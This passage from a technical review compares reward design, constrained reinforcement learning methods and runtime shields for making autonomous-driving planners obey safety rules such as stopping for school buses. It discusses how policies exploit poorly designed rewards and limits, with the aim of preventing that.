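### How general the effect is

Two other groups trained planners on PDMS, and neither saw the score fall. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used PDMS as a comparison for its own reward. *STEER* (2026) describes a planner whose reward was 80 to 90 percent PDMS, with the rest for correct formatting and for reasoning that matched the chosen path.

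| Planner | Reward | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Before reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| | PDMS | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| | Safety-layered | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| *STEER* | Before reinforcement learning | 97.9 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 80.3 | 86.5 |
| | Mostly PDMS | 97.4 | 97.3 | 92.3 | 90.2 | 91.2 |

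In both cases, PDMS training made the car better at staying on the road but lowered NC by half a point and TTC by one to two points. These losses are small compared with those of Ye and colleagues, and some of the difference may be noise, since STEER's TTC score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three evaluations. Still, both planners made more progress and kept a little less distance from other road users.

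STEER also reports a contrary result. Its model can either write out its reasoning before giving a trajectory or answer directly, and it learns when to do which. The researchers ran the trained model in three ways: always reasoning, never reasoning, and choosing for itself. When it chose for itself, it had an EP of 90.2 and failed the time-to-collision test in 7.7 percent of scenes. When it never reasoned, it had an EP of 89.0 and failed in 7.9 percent. The paper concludes that this controlled comparison shows no trade-off between progress and time-to-collision.

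The comparison supports that conclusion, but it varies how the model reasons, not the reward. All three versions had the same weights, which the same reward had already shaped. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning does bear on the reward. The share of scenes that failed the time-to-collision test rose from 5.8 percent before that training to 7.7 percent after it.

STEER's results table also gives an example of how little PDMS reveals about safety. The planner DiffusionDriveV2 has the same PDMS of 91.2, but beats STEER by 0.9 points on NC, 0.6 on DAC and 2.5 on TTC. STEER compensates by scoring 2.7 points higher on progress (EP). STEER's EP is also higher than the 87.5 of the human drivers, who had perfect scores for collisions, road departures and time to collision.

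### Paying for progress only after safety

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the trade by rewarding progress only on safe trajectories. With their chosen weights, the reward is

$$R = 2F + \left(1-\tfrac12F\right)S + \tfrac14\,F\cdot EP$$

Here *F* is 1 if the trajectory has full marks for NC, DAC and TTC, and 0 otherwise. *S* is a graded safety score between 0 and 1 that rises with the distance the car keeps from obstacles and the road edge, and with the time before its first violation. An unsafe trajectory earns at most 1 point and a safe one at least 2, however fast either is. The graded score matters because PDMS is zero both for a car that clips a kerb after three seconds and for one that drives straight off the road, so a failing policy cannot learn from PDMS which is closer to safe.

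The gate settles the choice when outcomes are known, but when they are uncertain, a policy can still risk safety for progress. If *S* is 0.5 in every scene, raising EP from 0.8 to 1 makes up for a fall in the share of safe scenes from 98 to about 95.6 percent. Under PDMS, the same gain would offset a fall to 89.8 percent, so the new reward cuts the permitted loss of safety by more than two thirds.

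Training the same starting model on the new reward gave the same EP as training it on PDMS (87.2) and better scores on all three safety metrics, as the table shows. NC and TTC stayed where they were before reinforcement learning. Progress probably still rose despite its small weight because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within each group of trajectories. When every trajectory in a group is safe, their rewards differ only in margins and progress.

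Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues trained their policy to correct its own failures. They had it drive the training scenes and collected the ones in which it crashed or left the road. For each failure, they searched a bank of human trajectories for a safe one close to the policy's attempt, then trained the policy on this correction and a description of what had gone wrong. When they skipped this stage and applied the safety-gated reward directly to the imitation-trained model, NC fell from 98.6 to 97.8 and TTC from 95.4 to 94.1, while EP rose from 81.1 to 88.8. The gate alone therefore did not stop the policy from becoming less safe as it made more progress.

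A second version of the correction stage used the human driver's trajectory from each failed scene. Its PDMS was 91.6, against 91.7 for the main version, but its NC was 0.6 points lower, its TTC was 1.2 points lower, and its EP was 1.8 points higher. Sun and colleagues note that such similar PDMS values "do not imply similar safety performance".

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, kept PDMS as the reward and added a gated bonus:

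$$R = \text{PDMS} + \lambda\, EP\,(2-EP) \quad \text{if } NC=DAC=TTC=C=1$$

A trajectory that fails any of the four tests gets no bonus. The bonus mostly rewards compliance, although Ma and colleagues describe it as encouragement to make progress. At an EP of 0.8, a compliant car already receives a bonus of 0.96 out of a possible 1, so driving faster adds little, while a crash loses the whole bonus. With λ = 1, raising EP from 0.8 to 1 offsets a fall in safe scenes to 92.0 percent, compared with 89.8 percent under PDMS alone.

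The measured benefit was tiny. Five more passes of training with λ = 1 gave a PDMS of 88.840, compared with 88.738 with no bonus, and λ = 2 gave slightly less than no bonus. A planner would gain the same 0.1 points by going from zero to full marks on about twelve of the 12,146 test scenes. Ma and colleagues give no margin of error for this gain, but in the other comparisons between their models where they do give one, differences of this size are indistinguishable from zero.

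They also tried subtracting an extra penalty for collisions and road departures. One version applied it to the part of the model that corrects the car's positions, and the other to the part that corrects its heading. Neither made the car safer. In one version, the number of scenes with a road departure rose from 497 to 502, and scenes with an NC below 1 rose from 204 to 208. In the other, scenes with a road departure rose to 522, while those with an NC below 1 fell to 201. Both versions had looked better than the original on a validation set of 497 scenes, which suggests that a sample this small is unreliable for judging rare failures. A larger penalty would do little if most of the remaining failures come from misjudging where the road ends rather than from hurrying.

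### Reward design at scale

The NAVSIM reward covers a single four-second path. In longer simulated drives, the policy's actions change the situations it faces later, and the design of the reward affects whether more training helps.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, began with Roach, a widely used planner for the CARLA simulator. Its reward adds separate terms for speed, position and orientation. The speed term rewards the car at every step for standing still at a red light, and lights in CARLA are red for much longer than green. Some policies therefore learned to wait through the green phase and collect more reward at the next red. Many of the policies that stopped doing this still slowed down as they approached a green light, apparently because reaching it on red would earn more reward.

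CaRL replaces the sum with one main term. At each step the car earns

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

where *RC* is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor *p* is 1 while the car keeps a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and smaller while it breaks it. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts a further *T* = 1. A drive can earn 100 points at most, so there is nothing to gain by loitering.

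When running a red light ends the drive, as in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, the car gains nothing by running it. A waiting car can still earn points, and although discounting shrinks their value, it never makes them negative. No wait is therefore long enough to make running the light worthwhile, unlike in the school bus example, where passing became worthwhile after 50 seconds. This protection covers only violations that end the drive, and like the bus penalty, it weakens when the car is unsure whether the rule applies.

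Jaeger and colleagues measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. With 256 samples in each training step, Roach's reward led to a score of 34 and CaRL's simpler reward to 21. With 1,024 samples per step, CaRL's score rose to 38 while Roach's fell to 2, because on many routes the policy learned to stand still in a good position. Large steps let many computers share the training, so the researchers could increase the total from 10 million samples to 300 million, which raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64. CaRL also hit other vehicles about one seventh as often as the original Roach. PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner, scored higher than CaRL, at 73, partly because it had information about the test scenarios that no real perception system supplies.

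Gigaflow, the 2025 self-play system that Sisask and colleagues built on, was trained at a much larger scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that Gigaflow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It varied its reward weights during training, so one policy learned a range of driving styles. The paper describes this as highly effective, but points out that developers now face the difficulty of choosing a range of weights instead of tuning one set. One end of that range can be a penalty that is too low.

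More training alone did not solve the problem in the paper's experiments. Its researchers trained planners through self-play for 100 billion steps, using either a simple reward or one that added terms for comfort and lane alignment. They measured collisions both among copies of the same policy and among cars that followed a standard hand-written model. The results differed between the two kinds of traffic, especially with the more complex reward. Sisask and colleagues saw a related weakness in their Tartu policies, which relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. A policy trained only with copies of itself can learn to push into a gap because the other car always yields. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern about self-play in general, and *TerraZero* (2026) adds that Gigaflow's cars all had the same driving dynamics and its maps were synthetic.

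### What simulated scores cannot show

PDMS does partly predict how well planners drive over longer periods. In the NAVSIM paper, 151 planners drove in a 15-second simulation where each could keep revising its path, and PDMS predicted their scores better than distance from the human driver's path did. But the paper cautions that a high PDMS does not guarantee a high score in the longer simulation, since small errors accumulate and other drivers respond.

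In NAVSIM itself, other road users do not react to the planner's car. If it cuts in front of another car, that car will not brake in response, and if that car then hits it from behind, the collision does not affect the score. Simulated traffic that does react introduces its own errors. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed the same recorded human drives in two nuPlan simulator tests, the drives scored 93.5 out of 100 among recorded traffic and only 80.3 among reactive traffic.

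The percentages also don't translate into failure rates on the road. A failure in 2 percent of four-second scenes would mean one every 200 seconds if those scenes were typical of driving, but NAVSIM deliberately leaves out easy ones, such as driving straight at a steady speed. The scores are useful for comparing planners on the same scenes, but they describe a planner without the runtime checks a developer would add. CaRL's results are even less representative of real driving in one respect, because its planner received perfect information about its surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues leave the transfer to real cars for future work.

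The largest gap is in traffic law. The first version of PDMS has no term for traffic lights or stop signs, and neither version has one for school buses. Suppose a school bus has stopped on the other side of an undivided road, with its stop arm out and the car's own lane clear. The reference planner's criteria are progress and avoiding collisions and road departures, so nothing in them would make it stop. A car that stops as the law requires and stays still for the four seconds gets an EP of 0 and a PDMS of 7/12, or 0.58, while one that drives past without hitting anyone can score 1.

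Such a scene would probably never appear in the test. To filter out faulty recordings, NAVSIM removes every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8. A driver with perfect marks for everything else would score below 0.8 by covering less than 52 percent of the reference planner's distance, and a driver waiting for the bus would cover none.

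## Training a policy under explicit constraints

With a single reward, the developer has to guess how large the penalty for a violation should be. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead sets a limit on the number of violations, and the training algorithm finds the penalty that keeps the policy under that limit.

### Reward to maximise, cost to limit

Researchers usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states a car can be in, the actions open to it, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost *c* and a limit *d*, and asks for the policy π that solves

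$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

Both expectations are averages over all the drives the policy might make. For the school bus rule, *c* could be 1 at the moment the car illegally passes a bus and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, *J<sub>C</sub>* is then the average number of illegal passes per drive. A policy that exceeds *d* is ruled out however much progress it makes, and the remaining policies are ranked by reward alone.

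Discounting can make *J<sub>C</sub>* undercount violations that happen late in a drive. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, an illegal pass one minute into the drive adds only 0.002 to *J<sub>C</sub>*. *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) gives each cost its own discount factor, so a developer can count late violations at nearly full weight.

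### How training finds the price

The most common solution is the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and cost into

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

The multiplier λ is a penalty in points per violation, like the earlier 5 points for passing a bus, except that training adjusts it. In each round, the policy trains to increase *L* while λ stays fixed. The training software then measures the average cost and updates the multiplier, with a step size η:

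$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. Ramirez and colleagues point out that setting η to zero gives an ordinary fixed penalty.

Suppose that every simulated drive includes one stopped school bus, that the policy loses 0.1 points for each second it waits, and that all waits between 0 and 100 seconds are equally likely. If the policy can predict the wait, it scores higher by passing whenever waiting would lose more than λ points. A fully trained policy therefore passes a fraction 1 − λ/10 of the buses. Suppose also that the limit is 0.1 passes per drive, which would be unacceptable on a real road but keeps the numbers simple. A multiplier of 9 meets this limit exactly. Training starts with λ = 0 and η = 5, and the policy takes one round to respond to a new multiplier.

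| Round | Multiplier during the round | Buses passed | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 100% | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 55% | 11.25 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 10% | 11.25 |
| 5 | 11.25 | 0% | 10.75 |

Round 3 begins with exactly the right multiplier, but the policy has adapted only to a multiplier of 4.5. It still passes 55 percent of the buses, so the update pushes the multiplier past 9. The car then stops for every bus in rounds 5 to 8 while the multiplier falls, and in rounds 11 to 14 the car exceeds the limit again.

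*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains the swings in Lagrangian training in terms of control engineering. The Lagrange multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call an integral controller. It keeps growing until the cost drops below the limit, and by then it is too large. In real training, noise in the measured cost adds further swings.

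A strict limit makes the overshoot last longer. With a limit of 0.01, a policy that passes every bus raises the multiplier by 4.95 in one round, but a policy that passes none lowers it by only 0.05, so an overshoot of two points takes 40 rounds to undo. Until then, the car is too cautious wherever it is unsure. If it is 40 percent confident that the stop arm is out, it will wait up to 36 seconds at a multiplier of 9 and up to 45 seconds at 11.25, even if the bus is parked.

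### Damping the oscillation

Achiam and colleagues proposed an early alternative, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), in 2017. At each update, CPO searches among policies close to the current one for the best one expected to stay within the limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, note that CPO's guarantees rest on idealised assumptions and that each update requires a computationally intensive calculation that is sensitive to approximation errors.

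In 2020, Stooke and colleagues kept the multiplier but controlled it differently. Writing *g* for the excess cost *J<sub>C</sub>* − *d*, their PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller sets

$$\lambda_t=\max\Bigl(0,\ K_P\,g_t+K_I\sum_{k\le t}g_k+K_D\,(g_t-g_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

Between rounds 3 and 4 of the example, *g* drops from 0.45 to 0, so the proportional term disappears and the derivative term turns negative. The multiplier can therefore start to fall before the sum does. But the developer has three gains to tune, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that settings that work on one task rarely transfer to another.

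Their method borrows from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) and makes two changes. The limit starts at the policy's current cost and tightens smoothly to *d*, so the multiplier never has to close a large gap at once. The method also estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or the policy's learning, and compensates for that drift. One of their tests was RacecarGoal, in which a simulated model car drives to goals while avoiding hazards. The table shows the share of training during which the policy exceeded its cost limit, for three standard learning algorithms.

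| Learning algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| TRPO | 64.3% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| TD3 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

ADRC helped PPO and TRPO, which learn only from fresh data, far more than TD3, which reuses old data. The PPO results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator, so the finished policy matters more. On a different task with a simulated swimming robot, PPO's violation rate at the end of training was still 28 percent with PID and 14 percent with ADRC.

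CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, adds an immediate correction to the multiplier whenever the policy is over the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

The gradient ∇*g* measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters, and α sets the strength of the correction. The correction is large where the cost barely responds and small where a small change could overshoot. It vanishes once the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change the solution of the original problem. On CarGoal, another driving task, with a limit of 25, CSPO finished at an average cost of 24.0, while PPO with a plain multiplier finished at 26.8 and CPO at 27.4. But on a running-robot task, PPO with PID earned about 39 percent more reward than CSPO while also staying within the limit.

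Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, trace part of the instability to the shape of *L* itself. In the earlier example of Ramirez and colleagues, with delay cos *x* and risk sin *x*, the curve stays concave whatever λ is, so adjusting λ only makes the solution jump between the two ends. The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term:

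$$\cos x+\lambda(\sin x-0.5)+\frac{\rho}{2}(\sin x-0.5)^2$$

The curvature at the correct solution, *x* = π/6, with the correct multiplier, is now about −1.15 + 0.75ρ. Any ρ above roughly 1.54 makes the curvature positive, so the correct solution becomes a local minimum. Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent form of damping and recovered the correct solution at every limit they tried.

Cheng and colleagues apply this idea to a policy that generates each action by refining random noise in steps. Their method, ALGD, met the cost limit on every robot task they tested, while several other Lagrangian methods earned high rewards by exceeding it. None of these experiments with ADRC, CSPO or ALGD involved road traffic.

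### A limit that permits passing every school bus

Better damping brings the policy to its limit sooner, but the limit itself may allow exactly what the developer wanted to prevent. Suppose that one drive in 100 meets a stopped school bus, and that the developer sets a limit of 0.01 illegal passes per drive. A policy that passes every bus has an expected cost of

$$J_C=0.01\times1+0.99\times0=0.01$$

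A policy with a measured constraint value of 0.01 satisfies a limit of 0.01. If the multiplier starts at zero, each update adds η(0.01 − 0.01) = 0, so it stays at zero throughout training. The policy therefore learns as if the rule did not exist, while the training log shows full compliance.

This is easier to miss when several rules share one limit. If the limit covers school buses, red lights and stop signs together, the policy gets the most reward by using the whole allowance on whichever violation saves the most time. That is likely to be passing a stopped school bus that takes 90 seconds to load.

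One repair is to count violations per encounter instead of per drive. To allow at most one illegal pass per 1,000 stopped buses, the developer can require

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{passes}-0.001\times\text{encounters}\bigr]\le0$$

This is still an expected-cost constraint, so the same training methods apply, and the policy that passes every bus now violates it by a wide margin. But because the constraint limits only an average, a policy can satisfy it while concentrating its violations on particular buses. In the example with a limit of 0.1, the policy that satisfies the limit passes exactly the buses that stay longer than 90 seconds, so a child who needs a wheelchair lift is at greater risk than one who boards quickly.

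### Limits in every state

A stricter formulation requires safety at every moment, from every state in which a drive can start. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as *h*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ 0 for all *t*, where *h* is positive in unsafe states. Using one multiplier for all states tends to make the policy too cautious on an empty road and still unsafe near a hazard, so their method uses a neural network to supply a separate multiplier λ(*x*) for each state. The multiplier could be 10 beside a loading school bus and zero on an empty road.

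A network that outputs a multiplier for each state is harder to train than a single multiplier. Raising the multiplier beside a loading bus can also raise it beside a parked one, because the states look alike, so the car stops for both. As the policy changes, training also covers different states, and the multiplier for a dangerous state can drop even though the danger remains. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the squared term from the augmented Lagrangian and train the network to match a calculated target for each multiplier. They report higher rewards and better safety than earlier methods.

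Rare states still contribute little training data. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a driving policy with a Lagrangian cost limit and address this problem by replaying high-risk experiences more often than ordinary ones. This helps with school buses only if the cost function rates illegally passing one as high-risk. A cost function based on collision probability and harm may not do so when the road is clear.

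Objective Suppression, the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps the limit on expected cost but changes how much progress counts in each state. It multiplies the reward's part of the policy update by

$$e^{-\kappa\sum_i Q_{C_i}(s,a)}$$

where *Q<sub>C<sub>i</sub></sub>* is the predicted future cost under constraint *i*. With κ = 3 and a predicted cost of 0.5, progress has only 22 percent of its usual influence. The update also pushes the policy away from predicted costs, more strongly the larger they are.

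Zhou and colleagues tested it in SafeBench, a set of dangerous scenarios in the CARLA simulator, with constraints on collisions and leaving the lane. They combined it with Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over when the predicted level of constraint violation is too high.

| Method | Progress reward | Collisions | Out-of-lane cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed penalty | 159.4 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
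| Recovery RL | 124.8 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| With Objective Suppression | 83.2 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

Collisions were two thirds lower than with Recovery RL alone, and the progress reward was one third lower. The paper describes the loss of progress as small, but a robotaxi operator would probably disagree. Each method had three training runs, and results varied widely between them, so the exact trade-off between collisions and progress is uncertain.

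### Limits on the tail and on every drive

A tail-risk limit applies to the worst drives instead of the average drive. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over, say, the worst 1 percent of drives. Chow and colleagues combined CVaR with the Lagrangian method in 2018. For the policy that passes every bus, the worst 1 percent of drives are exactly those that meet a bus, and their average cost is 1. A tail limit of 0.01 rejects this policy, because a policy within the limit can pass at most one bus in 100.

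The same limit fails for rarer situations. Suppose one drive in 10,000 reaches a flooded underpass and the policy always drives in. Out of 10,000 drives, the worst 1 percent is 100 drives, and only one of them has a violation. Their average cost is 0.01, so the policy complies. When the cost of a drive is either 0 or 1, this tail limit is equivalent to an expected-cost limit of 0.0001 per drive. The two limits differ only when violations vary in severity, for instance by impact speed.

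How much progress the policy gives up to improve its worst drives depends on how widely it has to be cautious. If it can recognise a dangerous situation early, it slows only there; otherwise it has to slow in every situation that might turn out badly. Training also becomes less efficient, because 99 percent of the drives no longer affect the estimated cost.

An almost-sure constraint allows violations only with probability zero. Costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if a drive has zero cost with probability one. The developer can therefore express the constraint by setting *d* = 0. The multiplier can then never fall, because no policy has an average cost below zero. In the bus example, the multiplier would have to reach 10, the penalty for the longest possible wait. If waits had no upper bound, no finite multiplier would be large enough.

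Obeying the bus rule adds only half a second to the average drive, given an average wait of 50 seconds on one drive in 100. Uncertainty can add much more delay. If the car can never be certain that a stop arm is folded away, only a policy that waits behind every school bus has a violation probability of zero. Suppose that on one drive in ten the car comes up behind a parked school bus that will stay for 20 minutes. Waiting behind each one adds two minutes to the average drive, 240 times the delay from the legally required waits.

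Cheng and colleagues describe a related difficulty with methods that guarantee safety in every state. These methods need a set of states from which the system can remain safe. The largest such set is usually unknown, so they use a smaller one and avoid some harmless states. In the robot benchmarks, the comparison method of this type had low costs but also low rewards.

### Constrained training on Waymo and nuPlan data

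Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested constrained training on recorded road traffic in December 2025. They drew 5,000 training scenarios and 1,000 validation scenarios from each of two datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan. A simulator recreated the scenes with surrounding vehicles that reacted to the car. The policy received simulated lidar distances, the car's state and ten waypoints, and directly controlled steering and acceleration. Training used the reward and cost described earlier, with a cost of 2 for a crash and 2 for leaving the road.

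They compared five algorithms. CPO, PPO with a plain multiplier and TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier work as described above. OnCRPO switches between improving the reward and reducing the cost, and P3O penalises cost above the limit. Each algorithm trained for 3.84 million steps with four random seeds. They then repeated the training with an added model that predicts how many steps remain before the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead. The policy receives this prediction. Each arrow in the table points from the result without the predictor to the result with it.

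| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo arrivals | nuPlan cost | nuPlan arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO, plain multiplier | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO, PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |
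| Recorded human drivers | 0.16 | 100% | 0.07 | 100% |

The lowest average cost was 1.15 on both datasets, about 7 times the human figure on Waymo data and 16 times on nuPlan. On each dataset, the policy with this cost reached its destination in only about two thirds of the scenarios. On Waymo data, however, the predictor raised arrivals for TRPO from 67 to 92 percent while the cost hardly changed. On nuPlan, using the predictor with TRPO more than doubled the cost. Only P3O improved on both arrivals and cost in both datasets.

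The paper does not state the cost limit, so these figures do not show whether any policy satisfied its constraint. Costs also varied widely between scenarios. For PPO on Waymo data without the predictor, the mean cost was 2.03 and the standard deviation was 8.03, which suggests that a small share of scenarios produced most of the cost.

Low cost on one dataset did not reliably carry over to the other. TRPO with PID had a cost of 9.70 on nuPlan after training on Waymo data, compared with 2.49 after training on nuPlan. CPO had a lower cost after training on Waymo (2.13) than after training on nuPlan (3.26), perhaps because the Waymo scenes are more varied. Even fairly slight noise in the lidar readings raised CPO's cost from about 2 to more than 10, while the cost of CPO with the predictor stayed below 3.

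### Weighing constraints against penalties

The experiment did not include a policy trained with a fixed penalty, so it does not show whether constraints work better than penalties. Ramirez and colleagues make that comparison on simpler tasks outside driving. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of the 20 penalty coefficients they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit this target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for updating a multiplier, 15 did. The multiplier method reached 84 percent accuracy at the target, compared with 74 percent for the penalty that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might find a suitable coefficient, but each attempt requires a full training run. The multiplier added about 5 percent to the training time, and under 2 percent in a second task.

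*A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics* (Kamran, Simão and colleagues, 2022) found a similar advantage for constrained methods in simulated merging. A reward designed for one kind of traffic could become unsuitable when other drivers behaved differently, but constrained methods stayed safe and efficient without retuning.

Ramirez and colleagues also consider the objections that a penalty suits a preference such as comfort better than a constraint does, since comfort has no sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, and that fixed penalties are simpler to use and often work well enough. The second objection is plausible where breaking the rule gains the car almost nothing, as with the road edge in the Tartu experiment. Ending the drive at a violation, as CaRL does for red lights, can also remove the gain without any multiplier.

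A more serious objection is that constrained training is unstable and that a policy that complies in training may not comply on the road. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties generalise no better and only shift the difficulty to choosing a coefficient. The reply is fair, but it does little to help a developer whose policy transfers as poorly as the TRPO policy trained on Waymo data, which has a cost of 1.15 on that dataset and 9.70 on nuPlan. Constraints also do not solve the problem of very rare accidents, because the multiplier depends on a cost estimated from the same noisy drives.

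The accountability argument holds only if the limit's unit is meaningful; otherwise an explicit limit is no easier to inspect than a penalty coefficient. A limit of 0.01 illegal passes per drive would let the policy pass every stopped bus if it met only one per 100 drives. A regulator could more usefully check a limit of one illegal pass per 1,000 stopped buses. On balance, constraints are the better choice for rules that a simulator can stage thousands of times, such as stopping for school buses, though any positive limit still allows the policy to break the rule sometimes for the sake of progress.

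### Choosing a method and monitoring the training

The choice of method depends first on the rule. A penalty is enough for a preference, but Ramirez and colleagues recommend directly enforcing any requirement that the planner's output can satisfy by construction. For example, a planner that can only output speeds up to the legal maximum needs no multiplier for speeding. Correcting actions at runtime extends direct enforcement to rules that depend on the surroundings.

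For the remaining requirements, a plain Lagrange multiplier for each rule is a reasonable start. If it oscillates, the developer can add PID control or the squared term of the augmented Lagrangian. Multipliers for individual states make sense when a single multiplier makes the car too cautious on empty roads and not cautious enough near hazards, if training includes enough hazardous states.

Constraints that can conflict also need an order of priority. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a toy car that could not always stay within its acceleration limit and keep the required distance from pedestrians at the same time. The car collided in 14 percent of cases when the two constraints had equal weight and in none when the pedestrian constraint took priority.

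During training, the following records reveal most of the problems described above:

- **Encounters and violations for each rule.** *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives violation rates for individual rules of the UK Highway Code, counting only moments when the rule applied. The best method kept speed violations below 0.1 percent for most of the training, but following distance remained difficult for every method. A pooled rate would have hidden this.
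- **The multiplier for each constraint.** One that never stops growing often means that the policy cannot satisfy the constraint. One that stays at zero may mean that the limit is too loose, as in the school bus example.
- **Recovery from violations.** Belouadah and colleagues record how often the policy exceeds its limit after the first 30 percent of training, how many epochs it needs to return below the limit, and how much reward it keeps meanwhile.
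- **The cost of every drive.** The average alone cannot distinguish many minor violations from a few disastrous drives.
- **Cost under changed conditions.** Tests with another city's traffic and with sensor noise show whether compliance depends on the training data.
- **Violations by length of wait.** If they cluster among the longest waits, the policy is still trading the rule for time.

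## Adding a shield that blocks unsafe actions

A shield checks each action the policy proposes at runtime and can catch violations that constrained training still permits. If the policy has learned to break a rule to save time, the shield can block the actions that would break it, provided that it checks for that rule.

### How a shield decides

Many times a second, the shield predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to and checks whether that state is in a set of safe states. If it is, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the shield either corrects the action as little as possible, for instance by braking slightly harder than the policy proposed, or replaces it with one from a backup controller.

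The safe set has to exclude more than collisions. A car doing 15 m/s five metres behind a parked lorry has not collided yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The set should therefore contain only states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Control engineers call such a set control invariant, and they usually call the shield a safety filter.

Methods differ mainly in how they find this set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, described below, computes it in advance from a written rule. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists several alternatives, including predictive filters, which search at each step for a sequence of controls that ends in a state known to be safe, instead of computing a set in advance. They correct the proposed action if no such sequence starts with it.

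### Shields built from a formal specification

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from a rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The school bus rule could read

$$\mathsf{G}\,\bigl(\text{arm out}\land\text{behind bus}\ \rightarrow\ \mathsf{X}\,\text{behind bus}\bigr)$$

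Whenever the car is behind a bus with its stop arm out, it must still be behind the bus one step later.

The engineer also supplies a coarse model of what the surroundings can do. Software then combines the rule and the model into a game. At each turn, the surroundings produce any event the model permits, then the car chooses an action. The car loses if it ever breaks the rule. Solving the game gives the safe set, which contains all the states from which the car can avoid losing whatever happens. The shield blocks every action that might lead out of this set.

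In one of the paper's examples, a water tank has a capacity of 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Those three seconds could add 6 litres, so the computed shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit that nobody wrote into the rules. For the bus rule, the same calculation would produce a speed limit. If the model allows the stop arm to swing out at any moment, the car has to slow down near every stopped school bus, even while the arm is folded away.

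Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the policy, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe actions. They prove that the shield interferes as little as the model allows. In a toy driving test, a car had to learn to circle a block without hitting the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed.

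The proof holds only while the world behaves as the model allows. If a driver does something the model excludes, this is scored as a win for the car in the game, and safety is no longer guaranteed from then on. More detailed models also take longer to solve. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a highway shield with a single rule, a safe distance of 20 metres. Computing the shield took 0.1 seconds for two lanes at a fixed speed and 50 seconds for three lanes with changing speeds.

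### A probabilistic shield at an intersection

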